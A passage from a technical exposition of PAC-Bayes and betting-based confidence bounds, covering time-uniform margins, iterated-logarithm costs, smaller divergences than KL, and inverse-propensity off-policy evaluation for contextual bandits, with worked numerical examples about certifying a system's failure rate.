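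The kl form is the best of the three for rare binary failures, but the order can change for graded losses. If each predictor's losses are 0.45 half of the time and 0.55 otherwise, with the same $C$ and $t$, the kl form has a margin of 3.0 percentage points because it treats the losses as coin tosses. The empirical Bernstein margin is 0.7 points, and inverting the betting bound directly gives 0.3 points.

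An operator can calculate every form of the bound and report the lowest certificate, because all of them follow from the same event of probability at least $1-\delta$. If the bounds were proved separately, the operator would have to divide $\delta$ between them, and an equal split between two bounds adds $\log 2\approx0.69$ to each one's numerator.

### Computing the bound

The general theorem bounds an average of log-wealths, but the operator wants a bound on the average failure rate. To get one, Jang and colleagues assign a candidate risk $h(\theta)$ to every predictor and maximise $\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}h(\theta)$ subject to the theorem's inequality, with $h(\theta)$ in place of $R(\theta)$. The true risks satisfy the inequality with probability at least $1-\delta$, so the maximum is an upper bound on the average failure rate with at least that probability. They prove that the best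 log-wealth is convex in the candidate risk, so a standard solver can find the maximum when the set of predictors is finite.

For binary losses the solver needs only the failure count, but for graded losses it needs every past loss, because the sum of logarithms cannot be computed from a few totals. Orabona and Jun give a version for a single system that stores only the running mean and variance.

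If the posterior covers a continuum of predictors, the operator has to estimate the average log-wealth by sampling from it. Log-wealth has no convenient upper limit, so the sample average could be far from the true average. Jang and colleagues draw $K=\lceil\log(1/\delta)\rceil$ separate groups of predictors. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a group's average log-wealth exceeds $e$ times the true average is at most $1/e$, so with probability at least $1-e^{-K}\ge1-\delta$, at least one group's average is no more than $e$ times the true average. They solve the problem for each group with the right side multiplied by $e$ and take the worst answer, with a small correction for sampling the risks. The total error probability is $3\delta$.

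The factor of $e$ remains no matter how many predictors the operator draws. In the running example with a KL term of 10, an overall error probability of 5% requires $\delta=1/60$, and if every sampled predictor failed 100 times, the certificate is about 2.4%. She would do better to use the kl form, which needs only the posterior's average failure rate. Ordinary sampling can estimate that rate accurately because it lies between 0 and 1.

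### The experiments

Jang and colleagues tested the bound on two small synthetic problems. In the first, the data are fair coin tosses $x\in\{0,1\}$, the predictors are $\theta=0$ and $\theta=1$, and the loss is $x\theta$. The prior gives $\theta=1$ a weight of 0.8 and the posterior gives it 0.9. In the second, the data are standard normal, the seven predictors have binomial weights, and the losses are graded. The sample sizes were powers of 2 from 2 to 32,768, with 20 repetitions each. The baselines were the bounds of McAllester, of London and Sandler, of Maurer, and of Tolstikhin and Seldin, all of which hold at a fixed sample size. They also compared the bound with a version of their own optimisation problem that uses $t\,\mathrm{kl}$ in place of the best log-wealth.

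The betting intervals were consistently narrower than the baselines, even though only they and the kl variant held at all sample sizes. In the coin problem, the kl variant gave the same interval as the full method because the two always agree for binary losses. In the problem with graded losses, the kl variant's interval was wider than the full method's and close to Maurer's bound.

The results appear as plots, but one point on the coin problem is easy to recompute. At 1,024 observations, half of them ones, the upper margin is 0.0555 by the optimisation and 0.0587 by the kl form with the same right-hand side. The optimisation's margin is about 5% smaller because it treats the two predictors separately. The kl form averages them first, which loosens the bound because the predictor $\theta=0$ never fails.

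The experiments test only part of what the theorem covers. Two of them use posteriors that were fixed in advance and hardly differ from the priors, with KL terms of 0.04 and 0.15. A third, with a continuum of predictors and at most 32 observations, has a KL term of 0.32. All three therefore test the theorem only where the KL penalty for searching over predictors is small, and none of them trains a predictor on the data.

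### Divergences smaller than KL

The KL term itself may be larger than necessary. Kuzborskij, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds*, replace it with a divergence that depends on how much of the posterior has moved as well as how far. With $r(\theta)=\frac{d\rho}{d\nu}(\theta)-1$, their divergence is

$$D_c(\rho,\nu)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\nu}\left[|r(\theta)|\sqrt{\log\left(1+c^2r(\theta)^2\right)}\right].$$

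They call it the ZCP divergence, after Zhang, Cutkosky and Paschalidis, whose work on online learning suggested it. It is at most of the order of $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}\cdot\mathrm{TV}}+\mathrm{TV}$, up to logarithmic factors. Here TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $\rho$ and $\nu$ give to any set of predictors. Since TV is at most 1, the new divergence is never of a larger order than $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, for all $t$ and $\rho$,

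$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}\left[\hat R_t(\theta)-R(\theta)\right]\le\frac{\sqrt2\,D_c(\rho,\nu)+2+\sqrt{\log(2\sqrt t/\delta)}}{\sqrt t},\qquad c=\frac{\sqrt{2t}}{\delta}.$$

Applying the same argument to $1-f$ bounds the gap in the opposite direction, which is the one an operator needs. The proof splits the posterior's average gap into the prior's average gap and a remainder weighted by $r(\theta)$. The prior's average behaves like a single fixed predictor, so an ordinary time-uniform bound covers it with no divergence term. For the remainder, the proof uses a convex-duality inequality instead of the Donsker-Varadhan formula. It then needs a bound on the prior average of $\exp\{S_t(\theta)^2/(4t)\}$, where $S_t(\theta)=t(\hat R_t(\theta)-R(\theta))$. The best constant bettor's wealth is at least this exponential, so the regret argument gives the bound.

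Suppose, as an example of when this helps, that the posterior gives one predictor a weight of 0.1 when the prior gave it only $0.1e^{-100}$, and spreads the remaining weight in the same proportions as the prior. The KL term is 9.9, but TV is 0.1, so the product is about 1. The KL term is large because the prior gave that predictor so little weight, and TV is small because only a tenth of the weight moved.

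Because of its constants, however, the new bound has a larger margin in this example. At 10,000 observations and an overall error probability of 5%, its margin is 7.6 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for Jang and colleagues' theorem combined with Pinsker's inequality. The new bound is tighter only when the KL term is much larger. For example, if the moved weight is 0.01 and its prior weight was $0.01e^{-10{,}000}$, the KL term is 100, and the margins are 7.0 points for the new bound and 7.4 for the other.

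Kuzborskij and colleagues also prove a version for log-wealth that implies kl and empirical Bernstein forms. This bound has a second divergence and more logarithmic terms. At 10,000 checks, its right side is 30.8 even when the posterior equals the prior, compared with 8.17 in the theorem of Jang and colleagues. The certificate for one frozen system rises from 1.46% to 2.0%.

Many posteriors that arise from training would not benefit. If a posterior concentrates where the prior put little weight, TV is close to 1. For example, with a uniform prior, the operator's posterior on an interval of thresholds of width 0.001 has a TV of 0.999. The result matters mainly for theory, because it shows that the KL term is not the smallest possible penalty. The paper leaves open what the smallest one is.

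### Stakes chosen as the data arrive

Researchers disagree about whether regret should guide the choice of stakes. Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas, who developed a widely used family of betting confidence sequences, argued that regret bounds tend to have loose constants and proposed stakes that follow the running variance of the data. Orabona and Jun replied that the regret of a universal portfolio is tight and that abandoning it is "a step back".

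*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an explicit formula for a Bernstein-type confidence sequence. The stake in round $i$ is the smaller of $1/2$ and $\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)/(\hat\sigma^2\,i\log(i+1))}$, where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance estimated from earlier rounds. In the running example, with 100 failures spread evenly over 10,000 checks, this gives a certificate of about 1.37%, which is tighter than the universal portfolio's 1.46%. But the formula sizes the stakes for a single system. If the operator uses the same stakes for every predictor and then chooses a posterior with a KL term of 10, her certificate is 1.94%, compared with the portfolio's 1.72%. The portfolio contains accounts for every stake, so she doesn't have to guess the KL term in advance.

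Recent work is still refining the stakes for single means. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) observes that the earlier strategies assume an endless stream of data and argues that a hard limit on the sample size calls for different strategies, which could suit an operator with a fixed review date. Adaptive stakes can improve the constants at practical sample sizes, but they cannot improve the rate set by the law of the iterated logarithm, as *The multiply iterated law of the iterated logarithm* (2026) explains.

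### Where the betting bounds stop

The betting bound is tighter, but it no longer has a simple formula. Catoni's bound is minimised by an explicit posterior, which reweights the prior by an exponential of the observed losses. Jang and colleagues have no such formula for the minimiser of their bound and leave finding one as an open problem. One can evaluate the betting bound for a given posterior, but searching for the best posterior requires solving the inner problem again at every step.

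Certifying that an average cost is low also requires a known upper limit on the costs. The bettor must bet that costs will be low, and without a limit, one enormous cost would make her wealth negative. If she instead bets that costs will be high, she cannot lose more than her stake, because costs are never negative. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) uses this to apply betting to nonnegative data without an upper limit, but this approach gives only lower bounds on the mean. To certify a low average when costs are unbounded, the operator has to return to the second-moment conditions of the previous section.

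The most serious restriction for a deployed system is the assumption that the conditional mean is constant. The game tests one claimed rate $m$ in every round, but if the risk changes, there is no single true rate. However, if the conditional risk is never below $m$, the wealth of a bettor who bets only on low losses is still a supermartingale, because each factor has conditional mean at most 1. Her certificate is therefore above any level that the risk never falls below, with the usual probability. If the failure rate was 1% in the spring and 3% in the summer, this guarantees only that the certificate is above 1%.

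Estimating a different quantity can avoid the assumption, but the interval is wider. *Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text* (2026) estimates what share of a stream of documents carries a watermark, a statistical signal that marks machine-generated text. In simulations with 20,000 documents and a constant true share, a betting sequence for a fixed share was about half as wide as an interval for the share realised so far. For failure rates, the Bernstein bound with observed squares already covers a changing risk, and its fixed-time certificate of 1.7% in the running example is about the same as the betting bound's.

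## What validity at all sample sizes costs

Howard and colleagues showed that many exponential bounds hold at all times with no loss of tightness, and Chugg and colleagues claim the same for the PAC-Bayes bounds they derive from forward supermartingales. This seems to contradict the law of the iterated logarithm, which implies that any bound that holds at all sample sizes must be wider than a fixed-time bound, by a factor that grows without limit as the sample size increases.

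The two claims are compatible. For any sample size $n$ that the operator names in advance, some time-uniform bound is exactly as tight at $n$ as the fixed-time bound, but no single time-uniform bound is that tight at every $n$. How much looser her bound is than the fixed-time bound depends on how much she knows in advance about when she will need the certificate.

### A bound tuned to one sample size

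For losses in $[0,1]$, the time-uniform version of Catoni's bound has this margin at sample size $t$:

$$\frac{\lambda}{8}+\frac{L}{\lambda t},\qquad L=\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\nu)+\log\frac1\delta .$$

With a KL term of 10 and $\delta=0.05$, we have $L=13.0$. An operator who expects to report after $n=10{,}000$ checks sets $\lambda=\sqrt{8L/n}=0.102$, which gives a margin of $\sqrt{L/(2n)}=0.0255$ at that $n$. The fixed-time bound gives the same margin, because Ville's inequality has the same right side as Markov's. Validity at all sample sizes therefore does not widen the margin at the planned $n$.

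At any other sample size, her margin exceeds the best fixed-time margin by the factor

$$\frac12\left(\sqrt{\frac tn}+\sqrt{\frac nt}\right),$$

which is 1.74 both at 1,000 checks and at 100,000. However long she monitors the system, the margin never falls below $\lambda/8$, or 0.0127. After a million checks it is five times the fixed-time margin.

*An iterated-logarithm price of anytime validity for log-optimal e-processes* (Corenflos, 2026) cites a similar result for tests. Nick Koning and Sam van Meer showed in 2026 that any valid test planned for one horizon induces an anytime-valid sequential test that matches it at that horizon, and they concluded that "anytime validity is free".

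Suppose we plan to reject the claim that a coin is fair if its first five tosses all land heads, which has probability 1/32 for a fair coin. After each toss, we compute the conditional probability that the test will reject, assuming the coin is fair, and divide it by 1/32. If the coin is fair, this ratio is a martingale that starts at 1. It rises to 8 if the first three tosses are heads, and after five tosses it is 32 if the test rejects and 0 otherwise. We can stop and report the ratio after any toss. But tosses after the fifth cannot change it, so a single tail among the first five leaves it at 0 even if the next hundred tosses are all heads.

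### Averaging over λ

An operator with no target date can average over many values of $\lambda$ instead of choosing one. For every real $\lambda$, the process $\exp\{\lambda M_t(\theta)-\lambda^2t/8\}$ is a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1. Its average over a distribution for $\lambda$ that does not depend on the data is also such a supermartingale, for the same reason that its average over the prior is. Statisticians call this the method of mixtures.

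With a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance $\beta$, completing the square gives the average in closed form:

$$\int \exp\left\{\lambda M_t(\theta)-\frac{\lambda^2t}{8}\right\}dN(0,\beta)(\lambda)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{s_t}}\exp\left\{\frac{\beta M_t(\theta)^2}{2s_t}\right\},\qquad s_t=1+\frac{\beta t}{4}.$$

The logarithm of the right side is a valid score for the master theorem. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $t$ and $\rho$,

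$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}\left[\frac{\beta M_t(\theta)^2}{2s_t}\right]\le L+\frac12\log s_t .$$

The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so

$$|M_t(\rho)|\le\sqrt{\frac{s_t}{\beta}\left(2L+\log s_t\right)} ,$$

and dividing by $t$ gives the margin for the failure rate.

The operator still has to choose $\beta$, but a poor choice does less harm than a poor choice of $\lambda$. The best $\beta$ for sample size $n$ satisfies $s_n=1+2L+\log s_n$, and the margin is then $\sqrt{s_n/(4n)}$. In the example, $s_n=30.4$, $\beta=0.0118$ and the margin at 10,000 checks is 0.0276. This is 8% more than the fixed-time margin, a gap that 17% more data would close. With the same $\beta$, the margin is 0.096 at 1,000 checks and 0.0089 at 100,000, compared with fixed-time values of 0.081 and 0.0081.

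Part of the 8% arises because the mixture bound is two-sided and the fixed-time margin of 0.0255 is one-sided, not because the mixture bound holds at all sample sizes. The mixture contains positive and negative values of $\lambda$, so it limits the error in both directions. Mixing over only positive values reduces $L$ by almost $\log2$, which lowers the margin to 0.0269.

Time-uniformity adds a term to $2L$, and this term matters less when the KL term is large. For a frozen system, whose KL term is 0, the same calculation gives a margin 24% larger than the fixed-time margin.

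The mixture also removes the need to guess the KL term. If the KL term turns out to be 100, the mixture with $\beta=0.0118$ has a margin of 0.0736 at 10,000 checks, within 3% of the fixed-time optimum of 0.0718. The bound with the single value $\lambda=0.102$ has a margin of 0.114.

### A missing factor of 2

Chugg and colleagues published this mixture bound as their Corollary 4.3, but with $L+\log s_t$ in place of $2L+\log s_t$. Their proof evaluates the integral correctly until the last line of a lemma, where they drop the 2 from the denominator of the exponent. In the example, the printed formula would give a margin of 0.0206 at 10,000 checks, which is smaller than even the fixed-time margin of 0.0255.

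The printed version of the theorem is false. A counterexample is a single frozen system that fails half the time. With $\delta$ set to one in a million and $\beta$ chosen to make the printed formula tightest at 10,000 checks, the margin is 0.0210, or 210 failures. The number of failures has a standard deviation of 50, so it falls more than 210 below its mean with probability about 13 in a million, but the theorem allows only one in a million for all sample sizes together.

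The correction also affects the claim by Chugg and colleagues that, for $s_n=n$, their bound beats McAllester's fixed-time bound by a factor of $\sqrt2$. The corrected bound is still tighter, because it contains $\frac12\log n$ where McAllester's has $\log n$. But in the example its margin is 0.0297, compared with 0.0333 for McAllester's, a gain of 11%. The slip does not affect their master theorem.

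### Stitching over epochs

The mixture's extra term, $\log s_t$, grows with the logarithm of the sample size, so the ratio of the mixture's margin to the fixed-time margin grows slowly but without limit. The mixture's margin is 14% larger at a million checks and 22% larger at a hundred million. Stitching, which divides time into epochs and uses a different $\lambda$ in each, can replace the logarithm with an iterated logarithm.

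We can use the same epochs, with the same shares of the error probability, as in the kl bound with time run backwards. For the epoch that starts at $2^k$, we tune $\lambda_k$ to the geometric middle, $2^{k+1/2}$. Every sample size in the epoch is within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the middle, so by the formula above the mismatch loosens the bound by at most 1.5%. The union bound over epochs adds the same term to $L$ as in the kl bound. This term grows like $2\log\log t$ and is 5.8 at 10,000 checks.

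Every epoch's supermartingale starts at the first observation, unlike in the backwards kl bound, so the divisor is the current $t$ rather than the sample size at which the epoch began.

The table compares the margins for a KL term of 10 and $\delta=0.05$. The stitched bound has each $\lambda_k$ tuned for that KL term.

| Checks | Fixed-time | One $\lambda$, tuned to 10,000 | Normal mixture, tuned to 10,000 | Stitching |
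|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0806 | 0.1402 | 0.0957 | 0.0964 |
| 10,000 | 0.0255 | 0.0255 | 0.0276 | 0.0307 |
| 100,000 | 0.0081 | 0.0140 | 0.0089 | 0.0098 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0129 | 0.0029 | 0.0032 |

The stitched bound grows more slowly than the mixture bound, but it becomes tighter only at about a billion checks. An operator who checks outputs by hand won't reach that many, so the mixture bound is the better choice.

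The stitched bound also depends on a guess at the KL term. Chugg and colleagues give a version that tunes each $\lambda_k$ to the confidence level alone. The KL term then stands outside the square root, and the margin is of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log\log t+\log(1/\delta)}{t}}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\nu)}{\sqrt{t\left(\log\log t+\log(1/\delta)\right)}} .$$

With this tuning, the bound in the table would have a margin of 0.034 at 10,000 checks. With a KL term of 100, the margin would be 0.149, twice the fixed-time value. Adding a grid of $\lambda$ values within each epoch would fix this but require another union bound.

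Both methods keep each $\lambda$ constant over all rounds, so they bound the plain average of the conditional risks even when those risks change. Methods that use a $\lambda_i$ that decreases from round to round do not bound this average when the risks change.

### Balsubramani's iterated-logarithm bound

In *PAC-Bayes Iterated Logarithm Bounds for Martingale Mixtures* (2015), eight years before the general recipe, Balsubramani obtained a PAC-Bayes bound with an iterated logarithm by averaging over $\lambda$, without epochs. The choice of averaging distribution makes this possible.

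The exponent $\lambda M_t-\lambda^2t/8$ is within $\frac12$ of its maximum only when $\lambda$ is within $2/\sqrt t$ of the best value. A normal distribution with a fixed spread gives this window a probability proportional to $1/\sqrt t$, so the log of the averaged exponential is about $\frac12\log t$ below the maximum exponent. But the best $\lambda$ is also proportional to $1/\sqrt t$, so a distribution that concentrates near zero does better. The density $1/(|\lambda|\log^2(1/|\lambda|))$ on $|\lambda|\le e^{-2}$ integrates to 1 and gives the window a probability of order $1/\log^2t$, which reduces the gap to about $2\log\log t$.

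Balsubramani observed that a data-dependent posterior and a data-dependent stopping time cause the same difficulty, since each makes the best $\lambda$ random. A single average over $\lambda$ therefore handles both. His key lemma bounds an exponential moment by $e^{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\nu)}$ for each posterior $\rho$ separately. If the posterior depends on the data, this factor must go inside the expectation, which the change-of-measure formula permits.

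His theorem uses the predictable variance and allows differences as large as $e^2$. Rescaled for losses in $[0,1]$, it reads as follows. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $\rho$ and for all $t$ from the moment that $V_t(\rho)$ reaches $3.46\left(\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\nu)+\log(4/\delta)\right)$,

$$|M_t(\rho)|\le\sqrt{6(e-2)V_t(\rho)\left(2\log\log\frac{15.9\,V_t(\rho)}{|M_t(\rho)|}+\log\frac2\delta+\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\nu)\right)} .$$

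The deviation appears on both sides of the inequality, so the operator solves for it numerically. For a system that fails 1% of the time and a KL term of 10, the theorem applies from about 5,000 checks onwards. At 10,000 checks the margin is 0.0082. The fixed-time Bernstein bound gave 0.0062 with the best $\lambda$ and 0.0074 with a grid. The margin that holds at all later sample sizes is therefore about a third larger than the fixed-time margin with the best $\lambda$.

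Balsubramani presents his bound as better than the fixed-time grid bound of Seldin and colleagues because it holds at all times and because its iterated logarithm contains the variance instead of the sample size. He calls the second difference "very significant" when the variance is small. In this example, the iterated-logarithm terms are 2.2 for his bound and 2.0 for theirs, so only the first advantage holds. He also writes their bound with a grid ratio of $e$, which gives it a leading constant of $(1+e)^2=13.8$, compared with 6 in his. A ratio of 1.1 reduces that constant to 4.4.

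He argues that his theorem is optimal because the law of the iterated logarithm holds for martingales and his earlier work contains a finite-sample counterpart for a single martingale. The rate is optimal, but the constant is larger than the law requires, and for very large variances his bound is about twice as wide as the law's envelope. He also describes the KL term as unimprovable in general, although later work by Kuzborskij and colleagues on smaller divergences showed that other penalties can replace it.

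### Why some cost is unavoidable

Half of the first $2^{k+1}$ observations arrive after time $2^k$, so each doubling of the sample creates a partly new opportunity for a large deviation. There are about $\log_2 t$ doublings up to time $t$. Keeping the total probability of error at $\delta$ leaves only about $\delta/\log_2 t$ for each, which adds roughly $\log\log t$ to $\log(1/\delta)$. Stitching adds twice that because its shares of $\delta$ must sum to $\delta$ over infinitely many epochs. Shares that decrease more slowly would bring the added term closer to the minimum.

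The law of the iterated logarithm makes the argument exact in the limit. Consider one frozen system whose losses are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose that for some $\varepsilon>0$ an upper bound has a margin below

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\log\log t}{t}}$$

at every sufficiently large $t$. Then with probability 1 the bound falls below the true failure rate infinitely often. Any certificate that is valid at all sample sizes must therefore have a larger margin than this at infinitely many of them.

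The law of the iterated logarithm does not determine how much wider the margin must be at 10,000 checks. In the running example, with $\sigma=\frac12$, its envelope exceeds the fixed-time Hoeffding margin only when $\log\log t$ exceeds 13, at a sample size with about 191,000 digits. The law also does not apply to an operator who will stop looking by a set date. An operator who never stops can use a narrower margin if her looks become very sparse. If she looks after 10 checks, then 100, then 10,000, squaring the sample size each time, she takes only on the order of $\log\log t$ looks by time $t$, and a union bound over them adds a term of order $\log\log\log t$.

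### An iterated logarithm in the growth of evidence

Corenflos proves a lower bound on a different quantity, the speed at which evidence against a false claim accumulates. The claim is that the observations are independent and normal with variance 1 and an unknown mean. Their true variance $s^2$ is less than 1, and their true mean is also unknown. An analyst might face this problem when testing whether a measuring process has become more precise.

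Corenflos measures evidence by e-power, the expected logarithm of an e-process under the true distribution. If the analyst fixes one horizon $t$, the best e-variable depends only on how far each observation lies from the mean of the earlier ones. Its e-power is $(t-1)\kappa$, where $\kappa=(s^2-1-\log s^2)/2$. If she knew the true mean, she could reach an e-power of $t\kappa$, so not knowing it loses her one observation's worth of evidence.

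The difficulty arises when one e-process has to be nearly optimal at every horizon up to $T$. Corenflos proves that its worst shortfall against an analyst who knows the mean is at least

$$\kappa+\left(1-s^2+o(1)\right)\log\log T ,$$

and he constructs an e-process that attains this rate without knowing $T$.

The iterated logarithm enters through the stopping times. Because an e-process must be valid under every distribution in the claim, its mean must stay at or below 1 even at stopping times that depend on the true mean $\theta$. The best e-variable for horizon $t$ factorises as

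$$s\,L_t^\theta\exp\left\{\frac{(1-s^2)\,t\,(\bar X_t-\theta)^2}{2s^2}\right\},$$

where $\bar X_t$ is the running mean and $L_t^\theta$ is a likelihood ratio, which is a martingale under the claim. The last factor is large when the running mean has strayed far from $\theta$. A stopping rule that waits for such an excursion gives the product a mean above 1. The law of the iterated logarithm determines how large the excursions get, and the e-process has to be scaled down to allow for them.

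Requiring validity at all sample sizes loses little in practice. For $s=0.5$, each observation contributes 0.32 to the e-power. At a horizon of 100,000, the formula's second term is 1.8, and the numerical upper bound on the loss is less than three fifths of that. The loss is therefore equivalent to fewer than four of the 100,000 observations.

The result concerns e-power and does not widen certificates or change the level of a test. The product of likelihood ratios is not an e-process, but an analyst who rejects the claim as soon as the product reaches 20 still has an error probability of at most 5%. This follows from Ville's inequality, because the product is a martingale with respect to a coarser record that contains only the distances from the running mean. The scaling matters when someone wants to take the product's value at a data-dependent time and multiply it by later evidence.

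The growth of the shortfall also depends on the problem. When the true variance is at least 1, the shortfall never exceeds $\log s$. When the claim specifies a single distribution and the analyst also knows the true one, the likelihood ratio is optimal at every horizon, so requiring validity at all sample sizes loses no e-power. Corenflos leaves open which pairs of claims and alternatives have an unbounded shortfall. He also notes that iterated logarithms appear in older lower bounds, including R. H. Farrell's 1964 result on the expected stopping time of one-sided tests.

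### When the schedule is known

Clinical trials usually have a last look, so in a group-sequential design the statistician fixes the looks in advance and divides the error probability among them. McPherson's threshold of 1.07% for each of ten looks corresponds to 2.55 standard errors instead of 1.96, so every interval is 30% wider than one for a single look.

The simplest equivalent for a PAC-Bayes bound is a union bound over the planned looks. Ten looks add $\log 10=2.3$ to $L$, which makes each margin in the running example 8.5% wider. This is a smaller relative increase than McPherson's because $L$ is already 13. A look every evening for a year adds 5.9 and makes the margins 21% wider.

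Another group-sequential design, named after Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, applies the same threshold to the running total at every look. It is strict at early looks and loses little at the last one. For a total with normal, independent steps, the reflection principle implies that the chance of crossing a fixed level at any time up to $n$ is at most twice the chance of exceeding it at time $n$. A one-sided 5% threshold that covers every look up to $n$ is therefore at most 1.96 standard deviations of the final total, which is at most 19% higher than the 1.645 needed for a single look at time $n$.

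This also explains why Howard and colleagues found no loss. The exponential bound puts its 5% threshold at 2.45 standard deviations, which a normal total exceeds with a probability of only 0.7%. Even if the earlier looks double this probability, it stays far below 5%, so the threshold doesn't need to change. An exact normal threshold has no such slack. However, group-sequential thresholds rely on the normal approximation, which is poor when failures are few, and they cover one fixed system instead of a posterior chosen from the data.

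An operator who knows only the range in which her looks will fall can do almost as well as one who has fixed ten dates. Suppose she will look only between 1,000 and 128,000 checks. That range spans seven doublings, so she uses seven epochs and splits the error probability equally among them, which adds $\log7=1.9$ to $L$. If she tunes each epoch for a KL term of 10, her margin is at most 9% above the fixed-time margin at every sample size in the range, however often she looks.

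This certificate gives no guarantee beyond the end of the range because no error probability remains, as with a group-sequential design after its last look. An analyst can avoid this by reserving some error probability at the start. If the seven epochs receive 4% and stitching over all later epochs receives 1%, the excess is at most 10% within the range and at most 25% at a hundred million checks.

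## Contextual bandits and judging a policy from logged decisions

In the examples so far, one checked output gave a loss for every predictor, because the operator could work out how each threshold would have handled it. This is no longer possible when the system chooses between actions. If it can answer a request with either A or B and answers with A, nobody knows whether B would have failed.

This is the contextual bandit problem. In each round the system sees a context, here the request, picks one action from a fixed list, and observes the loss of that action only. The name comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), where a gambler sees only the payout of the machine she plays. A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each context. The operator has a log of decisions made by a logging policy and wants a certificate for a different target policy before she deploys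 it. Statisticians call this off-policy evaluation.

### Inverse-propensity weighting

Suppose the target policy always answers with B. Half of the requests are easy and half are hard. B fails on 1% of easy requests and 3% of hard ones, so its overall failure rate is 2%. The logging policy chose B with probability 0.9 on easy requests and 0.1 on hard ones. A typical log of 10,000 requests looks like this:

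| Requests | Number | Answered with B | Failures of B | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5,000 | 4,500 | 45 | 1/0.9 | 50 |
| Hard | 5,000 | 500 | 15 | 1/0.1 | 150 |

B failed 60 times in 5,000 answers. This raw rate of 1.2% is too low because the logging policy mostly gave B the easy requests. Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for this by dividing each observed loss by the propensity, which is the probability with which the logging policy chose the action it took. The 15 failures on hard requests then count as 150, and the estimate is 200 in 10,000, or 2%.

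In general, let $\pi_i(a|x)$ be the probability that the logging policy gives action $a$ in context $x$ in round $i$, and $\theta(a|x)$ the probability under a target policy $\theta$. If the system took action $a_i$ in context $x_i$ and the loss was $\ell_i$, the weighted loss is

$$g_i(\theta)=w_i(\theta)\,\ell_i,\qquad w_i(\theta)=\frac{\theta(a_i|x_i)}{\pi_i(a_i|x_i)} .$$

Write $\bar\ell(x,a)$ for the expected loss of action $a$ in context $x$. Given the past and the context, the expected value of $g_i(\theta)$ is

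$$\sum_a\pi_i(a|x_i)\,\frac{\theta(a|x_i)}{\pi_i(a|x_i)}\,\bar\ell(x_i,a)=\sum_a\theta(a|x_i)\,\bar\ell(x_i,a),$$

because the propensities cancel. If the contexts are independent draws from one distribution, averaging over them gives the target's failure rate $R(\theta)$. The differences $D_i(\theta)=R(\theta)-g_i(\theta)$ therefore form a martingale difference sequence.

The cancellation requires $\pi_i$ to be predictable and positive wherever $\theta$ is positive. The logging policy $\pi_i$ can change between rounds, so it may adapt to earlier results. If it does, raw averages are biased even if all requests are alike. Suppose B fails half the time. The system uses B in round 1, and in round 2 it uses B with probability 0.1 after a failure and 0.9 after a success. The expected raw failure rate of B over the two rounds is 60%, because the system tends to stop collecting data on B after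 a failure. The expected value of the weighted estimate is exactly 50%.

### How small propensities widen the bound

One log gives an estimate for every target policy, so the operator can put a prior $\nu$ on policies and choose a posterior $\rho$ from the log. The martingale inequalities apply with $g_i(\theta)$ in place of the loss, but the weighted losses are larger and more variable than ordinary ones.

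Let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest propensity. Then $g_i(\theta)$ lies between 0 and $1/\varepsilon$, and its second moment is at most $R(\theta)/\varepsilon$, since squaring multiplies each weighted loss by at most $1/\varepsilon$. The Hoeffding-Azuma margin grows with the range, so it is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. The Bernstein margin grows with the standard deviation, so it is proportional to $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$. The table gives one-sided margins at 10,000 rounds for a KL term of 10 and $\delta=0.05$, using the best $\lambda$ for each margin.

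| Smallest propensity | Hoeffding-Azuma | Bernstein, variance at most $1/\varepsilon$ | Bernstein, variance at most $0.02/\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.026 | 0.061 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.051 | 0.086 | 0.012 |
| 0.1 | 0.255 | 0.193 | 0.027 |
| 0.01 | 2.55 | 0.611 | 0.086 |

The last column applies to a target that fails 2% of the time. In the worked example, the exact variance of one weighted loss is 0.155, about eight times the variance if the operator had checked B directly. The margin is 2.4 percentage points.

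Bernstein's inequality usually requires $\lambda\le\varepsilon$ here, since the differences can be as large as $1/\varepsilon$. An upper bound on a failure rate doesn't need this condition, because $D_i(\theta)$ never exceeds 1.

The operator doesn't know the variance, but she can use the bound on the second moment, as she did for ordinary failures. With the correction for nonnegative losses from the supermartingale recipe and any fixed $\lambda<2\varepsilon$, this gives

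$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}R(\theta)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}\hat R_t(\theta)+\dfrac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\nu)+\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda t}}{1-\lambda/(2\varepsilon)}$$

for all $t$ and $\rho$, where $\hat R_t(\theta)$ is the average weighted loss. In the example $\lambda=0.067$ gives a certificate of 5.9% at 10,000 rounds. With the same formula and the best $\lambda$, direct checks of B would give 2.9%. The betting bound, applied to the rescaled losses $\varepsilon g_i$, which lie in $[0,1]$, gives 6.0% without any $\lambda$. With a smallest propensity of 0.1, the 10,000 logged decisions are worth roughly 1,000 direct checks.

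### Learning while acting

The first applications of these inequalities were to a system that improves its own policy as it runs. The usual measure of its success is regret, the reward lost by not playing the best policy from the start, where reward is 1 minus loss. Seldin, Auer and colleagues (2011) bounded the regret for $N$ contexts and $K$ actions in *PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Contextual Bandits*.

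Their policy gives more probability to actions with high estimated reward and at least $\varepsilon$ to every action. The regret in one round has three parts: the error in the estimated regret, which the PAC-Bayes-Bernstein inequality bounds; the estimated regret itself, which the exponential form of the policy keeps small; and the regret from exploring, which is at most $K\varepsilon$. Lowering $\varepsilon$ reduces the regret from exploring but increases the estimation error.

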